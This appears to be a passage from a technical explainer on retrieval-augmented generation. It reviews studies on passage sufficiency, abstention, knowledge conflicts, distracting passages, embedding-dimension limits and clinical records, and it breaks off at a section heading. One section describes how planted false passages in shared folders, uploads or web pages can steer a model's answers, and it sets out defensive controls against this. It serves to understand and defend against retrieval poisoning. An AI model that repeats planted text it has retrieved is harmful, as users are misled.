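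If the passage is in the index, its rank shows how far the search was from retrieving it. If it ranks twelfth when k is ten, a larger k or a reranker may be enough to retrieve it. If it ranks outside the top 200, it probably uses different words from the question.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tested retrieval on 1,039 civil complaints from Korean citizens, which government experts had answered with legal citations. For 52% to 56% of the complaints, depending on the retriever, the top 200 passages included none of the cited laws. Kim and Lee attribute this to citizens describing their situation without legal terms. A law missing from the collection would produce the same result, so it makes sense to rule that out first.

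### Sufficient context

The passages a search returns may be relevant but still not contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this failure from a failure of the model by defining when passages are sufficient. A question and its passages have sufficient context if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages.

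For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient.

If the passages behind a wrong answer were insufficient, the search failed and the model should have declined to answer. If they were sufficient, either the model misused them or the passages were wrong. A system can apply the definition of sufficiency while it runs because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, passages that contain a false answer can count as sufficient.

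A language model can do this sorting fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 questions with passages. Joren and colleagues then compared how five models of 2024 answered questions from the same set:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
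| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The groups are small, at 63 and 52 questions, so a single answer moves a figure by almost two points. Still, every model gave some wrong answers when the passages were sufficient, and better retrieval would not have prevented those errors. When the passages were insufficient, the models declined to answer between half and three quarters of the time.

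On three larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even though the passages were insufficient. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Others came from the model's training, which supplied the whole answer or filled a gap between passages. All of them would still be unsupported claims in a legal brief.

### What newer models do with insufficient passages

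Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The search covered the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concerned features that first appeared in the wiki after that date, so neither the passages nor the models' training should have contained the answers. Averages over the models and their settings were as follows:

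| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions where the model denied that the feature exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Denying that something real exists is the opposite mistake to accepting a false premise. When a question mentioned copper horse armour, a recent addition, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give no protection. A legal assistant could make the same mistake about a law passed last month. Thakur and colleagues count a model as correctly declining to answer only if it admits that it lacks the information.

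Joren and colleagues found that models declined fewer questions with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, declined every question without retrieval and 18.6% with it. The two results are compatible because their questions had answers, so many of the refusals that retrieval eliminated were unnecessary.

Some fixes for a failed search make it harder for a model to recognise that the answer is missing. In *DeclineCraft*, raising the number of passages from five to ten lowered the rate of correct refusals from 56.8% to 51.7% on average over 11 models. Adding query rewriting and reranking lowered the rate for all 12 models tested, from 54.7% to 49.8% on average. A builder who makes these changes should also test the system on questions the collection cannot answer.

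Newer or larger models were not reliably better at declining unanswerable questions. With one search, GPT-5 mini declined 70.3% of them, while Qwen3-Next declined 13.0%. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026.

Evidence on those models comes from other kinds of test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without retrieval on multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was about 11 points for both Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, but Astra had already abstained on 63% of questions when the correct option was present. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't show that a model can tell when the correct answer is missing.

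In a similar test on clinical questions, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that even the better models abstained in fewer than 40% of cases after the correct option was removed. Results were better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test with questions about satellite images. Ten models declined to answer in at least 30 of 36 runs with insufficient evidence.

A separate program can check the passages before the model answers. Chen and colleagues built one, called RINSE, after finding that 12 small and medium-sized open models answered 40% to 99% of questions with insufficient evidence, despite being told to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. RINSE checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages are sufficient when read together. Given one example with sufficient evidence and one without, it scored the sufficient one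 higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. The builder still has to choose the score below which the system declines to answer.

### When a passage and the model's memory disagree

A model may ignore a passage because it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the answer stays the same when the investigator removes all the passages, it probably came from training. But recent models more often have the opposite weakness and accept whatever the passage states.

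In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered from memory and were then given the same sentence as a "new source", the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Models were less likely to switch to the false answer when the fact was well known than when it was obscure.

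Earlier studies had seemed to disagree about how often models follow a passage that contradicts their own answer. In one, models kept their own answer 47% of the time, while in another they followed the passage 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata points out that the first study only swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

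The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Models nearly always followed the false sentence when told to answer only from the document, and did so 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. An instruction to rely on the documents therefore helps when a model ignores them, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat their errors.

Facts that change over time may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least likely to change a model's answer on such facts. In medicine and law, builders often add retrieval to supply these facts.

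### Distracting passages

Sometimes the model answers correctly from the needed passage alone but fails when it receives the whole set. The likely cause is a distracting passage, one that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this by giving a model only the irrelevant passage and telling it to decline if the passage lacks the answer:

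distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model declines

A passage counted as hard if it scored above 0.8. Adding a hard passage beside the correct one lowered the accuracy of seven open models by 6 to 11 points. For example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, which another passage mentioned only to say that people wrongly connect it with the song. RARR made a similar mistake when an accurate page about reruns led it to change a correctly named broadcaster.

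Amiraz and colleagues also found that reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting. A reranker gives higher scores to text that looks like an answer, so the irrelevant passages it ranks highly tend to be convincing.

Newer models seem less sensitive, although the tests differ. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added either similar or random documents to the correct one. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% with the correct document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added and 70.7% with four similar ones. Grok 4.3's score fell from 74.4% to 68.2% with four similar documents, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by less than one percentage point.

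Removing only some distracting passages may help little. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled prompts of 128,000 tokens with one correct passage and varying shares of hard distractors. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

Their explanation concerns attention, the weights that set how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. Suppose a hard distractor attracts r times as much attention as an easy one, and hard distractors make up a share p of the distractors. In a long prompt, attention to the correct passage, relative to its level with no hard distractors, is roughly

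1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

If r is 20, attention falls to 34% of its original level when p is 0.1, to about 10% when p is 0.5 and to 5% when p is 1, so a filter that removes half of the hard distractors would raise it only from 5% to about 10%. In the experiments, filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, unless it removed nearly all the hard distractors.

Training can also make a model more resistant to irrelevant documents. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), such documents lowered a model's scores by 30% to 40% before it was trained on questions that included them, and by 10% afterward.

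### Better retrieval and worse answers in Korean civil complaints

Kim and Lee reported that better retrieval was associated with worse answers to the Korean complaints. They combined three retrievers, two rerankers and two language models into 12 systems, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the expert's. They then tested whether answer quality was related to recall, the share of relevant laws that appeared in the top 200 passages, and to a ranking score, which measures how near the top those laws came after reranking.

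In one GPT-4o system, the odds of a correct answer were 73% lower at full recall than at zero recall, with the ranking score held constant. Kim and Lee conclude that too many documents overwhelm the model. But every model received exactly 20 passages, so higher recall among the top 200 did not make the prompt longer.

The study also offers only weak evidence that retrieving more of the right laws harms answers. Higher recall was associated with worse answers at a statistically significant level in only three of the 12 systems, and in several others it was associated with better ones. Better ranking was linked to better answers much more consistently. That link was significant in half of the 36 comparisons, always in the expected direction. These results support putting the right laws near the top of the search results.

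Kim and Lee also asked GPT-4o why each wrong answer was wrong. For the systems that used GPT-4o to answer, it attributed about 72% of the errors to misinterpretation and about 27% to retrieval. The retrieval figure is hard to reconcile with the search results, which contained no relevant law for more than half of the complaints. The evaluation prompt included the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, so GPT-4o could not check what the search had found. An investigator should read the passages instead of asking a model to guess the cause.

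### Outdated and planted passages

Even if the answer matches a sufficient passage, the investigator still has to compare that passage with the official source and check its date, edition and jurisdiction. Sorting by date alone isn't enough, because a recent blog post doesn't replace an older guideline that is still in force.

False passages are also a security problem. Anyone who can write to the collection can influence the answers, whether through a shared folder, an uploaded file or a public web page that the system searches. Jeripity Venkata's results show that very little text may be enough, at least when the model sees no other source. Telling the model to be careful may not help much. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with one misleading passage among five and found that prompting them to abstain failed.

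The main defences work outside the model:

- **Control of sources.** The organisation limits who can add or change documents, reviews them before indexing and keeps uploads and web pages apart from approved material.
- **Provenance.** The system stores each passage's origin, date, version and history of changes. If a document turns out to be false, staff can withdraw it and find the answers that relied on it.
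- **Cross-checking.** For important claims, the system looks for a second source that is independent of the first. Several copies of the same text count as one source.

The case for these controls rests mostly on reasoning, because the experiments described here test how models react to false text, not whether such controls keep it out. There is some indirect evidence for cross-checking, since models followed false sentences less often after first answering from memory. However, answering from memory first would also make them less likely to follow a true update.

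Letting the model settle conflicts between passages is also risky. Earlier studies reviewed by Jeripity Venkata found that models prefer the passage that agrees with their memory. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes existing methods for resolving conflicts as biased towards either the passages or the model's memory. When passages disagree about a dose or a filing deadline, a person should compare the sources.

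### When to decline

A system should decline to answer when the passages it retrieved are insufficient and another search does not help, or when reliable sources conflict and it cannot determine which one applies. It should then state which fact is missing and show the closest passages, so that the user can continue the search.

Declining more often prevents errors but leaves more questions unanswered. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes this trade with two measures: coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. *EarthRecord* provides a good example. It includes 41 answerable questions that required a map, and each model tried each question three times. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

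| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 88 |
| Wrong | 1 | 25 |
| Declined | 72 | 10 |
| Coverage | 41.5% | 91.9% |
| Error rate among answers | 2.0% | 22.1% |

Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring method that deducts c points for each wrong answer. Under this method, Astra gets 50 − c points and Sol gets 88 − 25c. If c is 1, Sol scores higher, with 63 points to Astra's 49. If c is 3, Astra scores higher, with 47 points to Sol's 13. Their scores are equal when c is about 1.6, so Astra is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

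This calculation leaves out the work of answering the 72 declined questions another way. Some of Astra's refusals were also unnecessary. Across a wider set of questions, it declined 25 on all three tries, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

A developer can adjust the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors by setting a threshold for answering. Joren and colleagues combined the model's own confidence rating with a label for whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, and the system did not answer when the combined score was too low. The share of given answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%, though Gemma showed no gain on one of the harder question sets.

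Training a model to decline has given mixed results. After Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples that included "I don't know", it declined less often. In *DeclineCraft*, a small model trained to decline did so on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

The software around the model must also let it decline to answer. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models stored notes that contained an outdated number. The leading models never repeated it when they could decline, but gave it 72% to 100% of the time when the answer form required a number. A hospital system that asks a model to fill in a dose should therefore let it leave the dose blank and send the question to a pharmacist.

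## Why scoring passages one by one loses links between records

Flat retrieval scores each record separately, so it cannot use the connections between records. When an answer depends on several records and the question doesn't mention what connects them, retrieval can miss some of them even if the builder has added every document, chosen a good retriever and written a careful prompt.

### The Alder example

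Suppose a collection holds 1,001 short records. One lists Corvid Holdings as the owner of Alder Ltd. Each of the other 1,000 gives the director of one holding company, and Corvid is one of those companies. A user asks, "Who directs the company that owns Alder Ltd?"

A person would find the ownership record, read the name Corvid, and then look up Corvid's director. A flat retriever searches only once, and the question does not contain the name Corvid, so it cannot distinguish Corvid's director record from the other 999.

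Now suppose a second collection has the same 1,000 director records, but Dunlin Holdings owns Alder. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Record | Score if Corvid owns Alder | Score if Dunlin owns Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of Alder Ltd | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Director of Corvid Holdings | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Director of Dunlin Holdings | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The director records score the same in both collections, because neither their text nor the question has changed. Dunlin's director therefore ranks above Corvid's in both, which is right in the second collection and wrong in the first. A different scoring formula could reverse the order, but the ranking would then be wrong in the second collection.

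With k = 20, the ownership record takes one place, and the same 19 director records fill the rest whichever company owns Alder. If each of the 1,000 companies is equally likely to be the owner, the right director is among those 19 1.9% of the time. A larger k raises the chance only roughly in proportion, to 9.9% with 100 passages and just under 50% with 500.

Changing the type of retriever makes no difference. BM25 uses word counts from the whole collection, but only for words in the question, and those counts are the same in both collections. A reranker that processes the question with one passage at a time has the same weakness. A model that processes 200 candidates together could detect the link, but the right director would be among those 200 only about 20% of the time.

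A second search solves the problem. Once the system has read the ownership record, it can search for "director of Corvid Holdings", a query that shares a name with the right record. A knowledge graph can also solve it by storing the link between the two companies for a program to follow.

### What the argument proves

The example proves that no method of scoring records one at a time can find the right ones in every collection of this kind, unless k is large enough to return nearly every record. Larger embeddings and better training do not remove this limit, because the information needed to choose the right record is in a different record.

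Flat retrieval can still work when an answer needs two facts. One passage may state the link, as when an annual report describes Ruth Hale as the director of "Corvid Holdings, the parent company of Alder Ltd". The collection may also be small. If there are only 15 holding companies, all 16 records fit within the top 20, and the language model only has to join them correctly.

Many questions also name everything the search needs. "Do Alder Ltd and Corvid Holdings have the same auditor?" needs two records, but each shares a company name with the question. If the companies are well known, the model may even supply the name of Alder's owner from its training data when it rewrites the query. The failure rate for real collections, such as patient charts, therefore can't be inferred from this argument and has to be measured.

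A builder can also write links into the passages before indexing them. If Corvid's director record includes the words "parent of Alder Ltd", one search will find it. This works well for a few links that users often need, but supporting long chains of links this way takes a lot of resources.

*SeedER* (2026), a paper on searching knowledge graphs, includes a theorem about how much information must be stored to rank entities one by one. It considers n entities and at least three relations, each of which links every entity to one other at random. The system may process the whole graph in advance and attach any information to each entity. It must then rank the entities one by one to answer questions that follow a chain of relations. For chains whose length grows with the logarithm of n, each entity needs on the order of n log n bits of attached information on average, about enough to write out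 one relation for the whole collection.

If the system may return only one entity, the bound is roughly a quarter of log₂(n!). For a million entities, that is about 4.6 million bits per entity, while an embedding of 4,096 32-bit numbers holds about 131,000 bits. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem applies as n becomes very large. It also assumes random links, while real ownership or referral records have patterns that would take less space to store.

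### Other facts that depend on more than one passage

Links between entities are not the only thing that flat retrieval loses. The examples below are also invented.

Splitting a document can separate a sentence from the names and dates it depends on. A clinic letter might begin with the patient's name, the drug and the date, while its fourth paragraph reads "Reduced to 5 mg because of dizziness." A search for the patient's name may miss that passage, or the model may connect it with the wrong drug. Repeating these details in every passage helps, and so does attaching headings.

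One entity may also appear under several names. A contract might refer to "Corvid Holdings", a later letter to "CHL" and an appendix to "the Parent". A search for the full name can find the contract and miss the other two. Dense retrieval helps with ordinary synonyms, but an embedding model cannot link "the Parent" to Corvid in this file unless the passage includes the definition.

Some records cancel earlier ones. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg of a drug in January and lowers the dose to 3 mg in June. Both notes match the question "What dose does the patient take?", and the January note gets the same score whether or not the June note exists. If only the January note is among the top-k passages, the model will give an outdated dose and cite a genuine record for it.

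The correct answer can also depend on the absence of a record. If a patient has never had a colonoscopy, the chart may not record that fact. The retriever returns its top 20 passages anyway, which might include a leaflet about colonoscopies and a note about the patient's brother. Those passages do not show whether the other 400 passages in the chart record a colonoscopy. To answer safely, the system has to check every record or query a complete list of procedures.

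The model cannot compute a correct total when there are more than k relevant records, unless a passage already gives the total or combines several records. If a supplier sent 64 invoices and k is 20, the model receives at most 20 of them. Its sum will be too low, and nothing in the prompt will show that invoices are missing. If the system instead keeps a table with one row per invoice, a program can add up all the rows.

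### How missed records add up

Even when the question gives the retriever enough to find every record, needing several of them makes a complete answer less likely. If the search finds each needed record with probability r, and the misses are independent, the probability of finding all m of them is

P(all found) = r^m

For four records that the search finds 90% of the time each, this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Other values are as follows:

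| Records needed | Each found 80% of the time | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% | 66% | 92% |

Misses are rarely independent. If the search tends to miss all four records on the same questions, for instance because those questions use an unusual abbreviation, it could find all four up to 90% of the time. If it never misses more than one record on the same question, the figure falls to 60%.

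Average recall can hide this problem. In the Alder example, the search nearly always finds the ownership record, but it finds the right director, and so both records, for only 1.9% of questions. Its average recall is still about 51%. For questions like these, a better test of a retriever is how often it finds every needed record.

### A separate limit on single-vector embeddings

Dense retrieval also has a geometric limit. Most dense retrievers store a single embedding, or vector, for each document. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many numbers that vector needs for every possible set of k documents to be the top-k result for some query.

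The 2026 version of their paper gives each document and each query a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, meaning that the vector has d numbers. The score is the inner product of the two vectors. A query retrieves a set of k documents with margin γ if every document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If some query can do this for every possible set of k documents out of n, then

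d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof works by counting how many query vectors fit into the space. Two different sets of documents, S and T, each have a query vector that retrieves them. S contains a document x that T lacks, and T contains a document y that S lacks. The query for S scores x at least 2γ above y, and the query for T scores y at least 2γ above x. Since document vectors have length 1, x and y are at most 2 apart, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart.

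Balls of radius γ around two different query vectors therefore cannot overlap. All the balls lie inside a larger one with radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the larger ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d = (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. Each set of documents needs its own ball, so C(n, k) cannot be higher than this number.

For example, 100 documents form 4,950 pairs. With a margin of 0.1, the bound is log 4,950 / log 11, or about 3.5, so the embeddings need at least four dimensions. Current embedding models easily meet this requirement, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The bound grows slowly with the size of the collection, reaching only 19 dimensions for pairs drawn from ten billion documents.

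The limit looks more serious for larger sets. For a million documents and the same margin, Weller and colleagues list a minimum of 52 dimensions when k is 10, 425 when k is 100 and 3,296 when k is 1,000. They note that most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

However, the figures for k = 100 and k = 1,000 do not mean much. In *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026; not the BioRAG team) calculated the largest score gap that any embedding can guarantee for every set of up to k documents. In a large collection, this gap is about 1/√k. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible in any number of dimensions once k is above about 25. A system that had to retrieve every set of 100 documents would have to accept a smaller gap.

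### Testing the limit with freely chosen vectors

A lower bound does not show how many dimensions are enough, so Weller and colleagues ran an experiment without text, in which they could freely adjust the numbers in every document and query vector. They created a query for every pair of documents and used gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, to make each query rank its two documents first. They then added documents one at a time until training no longer reached 100% accuracy.

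Four dimensions were enough for 10 documents, 10 for 36, and 45 for 626. For 100 documents, the vectors needed 19 dimensions, almost five times the theoretical minimum of four. The task should be harder for a real embedding model, which has to produce its vectors from text without access to the right answers.

The researchers fitted a cubic curve to these results and extended it to the sizes real models use. They estimated that 1,024 dimensions are enough for every pair among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions for about 250 million. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the results, which stop at 45 dimensions.

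The curve also depends on how the researchers trained the vectors. They used InfoNCE, a common training objective that favors vectors that score a query's own documents above the others. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, found that another objective, the sigmoid loss, succeeded in far fewer dimensions. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, each query vector was the average of its documents' vectors. This left fewer numbers to adjust, yet the number of dimensions needed grew no faster than the logarithm of the number of documents. Weller and colleagues accept that the difference between training objectives raises open questions.

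### What the LIMIT test found

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a test in very simple language. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 questions have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and exactly two profiles answer each one. All the correct answers come from a group of 46 profiles, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

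The researchers also ran a small version with only the 46 profiles. The table gives recall for three of the six single-vector models, followed by a multi-vector model, GTE-ModernColBERT, and BM25:

| Retriever | 50,000 profiles: top 2 | Top 100 | 46 profiles: top 2 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
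| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |

Promptriever, the best of the six, missed more than four fifths of the correct profiles even when it could return 100. Qwen3's 73.8% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because picking 20 of the 46 profiles at random would find 43% of the correct ones.

The theorem does not explain these poor results. In the free-vector experiment, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the embeddings in the table have between 3,072 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that the models have other weaknesses. Longer embeddings scored better for most models, but part of the difference came from cutting down embeddings that were not designed to be shortened.

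LIMIT is also an unusual test, because few real collections have users who ask for nearly every possible pair of documents. Weller and colleagues measured how much the correct answers to different questions overlap, and LIMIT scored 28.5 while four other datasets scored 0.6 or less. They argue that ordinary tests are too easy because they sample so few combinations of documents. QUEST, for example, has 3,357 questions, while its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10^91 sets of 20.

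The argument is strongest for questions that join conditions with "and" or "or". A lawyer might ask for judgments from 2019 or by a particular judge, and the matching judgments may have nothing else in common. The theorem does not show which of these questions will fail, and it does not cover systems that may miss a few combinations.

### Replies to the geometric explanation

Later papers mostly agree that single-vector models do badly on LIMIT, but disagree about why. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT if relevant documents only have to outscore the others by some margin, however small. In general, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for sets of k documents, regardless of collection size.

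The construction is simple. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). A query vector then holds the five coefficients of a polynomial, and its inner product with document j is the polynomial's value at j. To retrieve documents 12 and 57, choose

−(j − 11.5)(j − 12.5)(j − 56.5)(j − 57.5)

This is positive at 12 and 57 and negative at every other whole number. The same method works for any other pair.

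No working system could use these vectors because the gaps between scores are too small. A formula from Bangachev and colleagues gives a guaranteed margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 documents when all vectors have length 1. Rounding the numbers to save memory would scramble the ranking. The theorem in the first version of Weller and colleagues' paper had no margin, and they added one partly for this reason.

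Bangachev and colleagues proved that achieving the best possible margin for sets of k documents from a collection of n requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), and that this many are enough. The number required therefore grows only slowly as the collection gets larger, which helps to explain why embeddings with about 1,000 numbers can be used to search billions of items.

If there is enough room, the models must be using it badly. S and colleagues suggest imagining that every item a person can like has its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and that a profile's vector is the sum of its items' directions, scaled to length 1. A profile with 48 items then scores about 1/√48, or 0.14, for each of them. With 1,024 dimensions, random overlap between directions adds noise of around 0.03, so the right profiles should usually rank near the top.

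Real embeddings are much less tidy. In the small Qwen3 model that S and colleagues tested, the vectors for "black tea" and "iced tea" were only 33 degrees apart, and even those for "feta cheese" and "wrestling" only 62. The scores of relevant and irrelevant profiles therefore overlap, and a larger collection contains more irrelevant profiles that happen to score high. With real text, too, recall in the top ten dropped by roughly 20% when the researchers added a million web passages to a set of scientific abstracts.

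The two teams disagree about whether training on similar examples would fix this. Weller and colleagues trained a model on questions about other items, but its recall in the top ten never exceeded 2.8%, so they concluded that unfamiliar text was not the main problem. S and colleagues trained the small Qwen3 model on some of LIMIT's own questions and tested it on the rest, and its recall rose from about 1% to 40%.

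Part of that gain probably came from learning which 46 profiles are ever correct. After training, the top 50 results contained every correct profile, and picking ten of the 46 at random would give a recall of 22%. But training on a variant whose questions each mention two items raised recall in the top ten to 57%, even though the top 50 did not contain every correct profile, so some of the improvement seems to be real.

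But training on LIMIT made the model much worse at web search. On MS MARCO, a standard test of that task, the share of relevant passages in the top 100 fell from 63% to 38%. A firm that trains its retriever on one difficult type of question should check that it still works on ordinary ones.

### Good query vectors exist but are hard to find

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes on 20 datasets, most based on real search tasks. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each question, used the known answers to calculate a query vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. They then compared this vector with the one a trained model produced from the question alone.

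With the calculated vectors, recall was above 95% on nearly every dataset, even for a small document model with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a dataset in which the median question has 529 relevant documents. Recall for the trained models was rarely above 50% and often below 25%. Extra training helped them memorise but not generalise. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that need reasoning to match with documents, the larger of the two models reached 98% on its training questions and 25% on new ones.

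The 95% is a ceiling that no working system should expect to reach, because calculating those vectors requires the answers. For the Alder question, some query vector does place Corvid's director first, but a model that receives only the question cannot work out which one. More training cannot close the gap between the ceiling and the trained model on questions of this kind, because the model is missing information.

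Even when the question contains enough information, learning the right vector may be impractical. Wikum and colleagues constructed a search task that a small neural network could solve perfectly. They proved that a broad class of learning methods, including common forms of gradient descent under certain conditions, would need an exponential number of steps to do better than chance. The task is artificial, so the proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

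### How lexical and multi-vector retrieval partly escape

BM25 did well on LIMIT because it effectively gives every word in the vocabulary its own dimension. A question about quokkas matches the profiles that contain the word, whatever else they list. This advantage disappears when the wording changes. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3. That put BM25 below most of the single-vector models.

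Multi-vector retrieval keeps a separate vector for each token of a document, so a profile with 48 items no longer has to fit into one vector. To score a document, the system finds the document token most similar to each question token and adds up the similarity scores. This makes the index larger and scoring slower, although newer methods have reduced both problems.

Multi-vector models also learn much better from examples. In Wikum and colleagues' test on LIMIT, a large single-vector model learned its training questions perfectly but reached only 6.8% recall on new ones, while a multi-vector model reached 99.8%. S and colleagues found that their multi-vector model lost only about one point on MS MARCO after similar training.

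Two proofs suggest that the difference is fundamental. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) compares how well the two designs can approximate similarity scores. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) extended the result to ranking. They described a family of questions and documents for which the size of single-vector embeddings must grow exponentially, while the size of multi-vector embeddings grows only polynomially. On ANDOR, a test based on this construction, leading single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

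A language model that reads all the documents together can do better still, if they fit in its prompt. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly. It would also easily handle a small version of the Alder collection. BM25 and multi-vector retrieval would still fail on the full collection with a single search, because they too score each director record without using the record that names Alder's owner.

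## Answering from patient records by one search, repeated search or long context

Patient charts are a practical test of flat retrieval because the facts needed for one answer may be in notes written years apart. If a single search isn't enough, the system can put as much of the chart as fits into the model's prompt, or the model can search repeatedly, using each result to choose the next search. Neither option requires a new index.

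### What makes a chart hard to search

Some patient records are very long. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 10,000 patients at University Medicine Essen, a German hospital. Duplicates made up a median of 33.5% of each patient's documents. After the duplicates were removed, the median patient had 52 documents and 1% of patients had at least 937.

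Clinical staff copy text from one note into the next. Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026), in *Temporal Evidence Allocation for Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, note that cancer records repeat the original diagnosis in report after report, while a recurrence or a change of treatment may appear only once. A search for the course of the disease can therefore return only copies of the diagnosis in its top k results.

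Dates are unreliable too. In Essen, the date in the hospital's system matched the date in the document's text for only 58.8% of documents, and for 36.5% the two were more than a day apart. The 58.8% is an upper limit, because documents with no date in their text counted as matches. These mismatches make it hard to tell which of two notes about a changing condition is later.

Models lose accuracy on patient records even when the whole record fits in the prompt. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions built from 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 17 models, answered 79.1% correctly when given only the relevant evidence and 68.7% when given the whole record up to that date. The other models lost between 8 and 23 points. The records averaged only about 31,000 tokens, so Gemini's lower score reflects a failure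 to use facts that were in its prompt.

### Giving the model as much of the chart as fits

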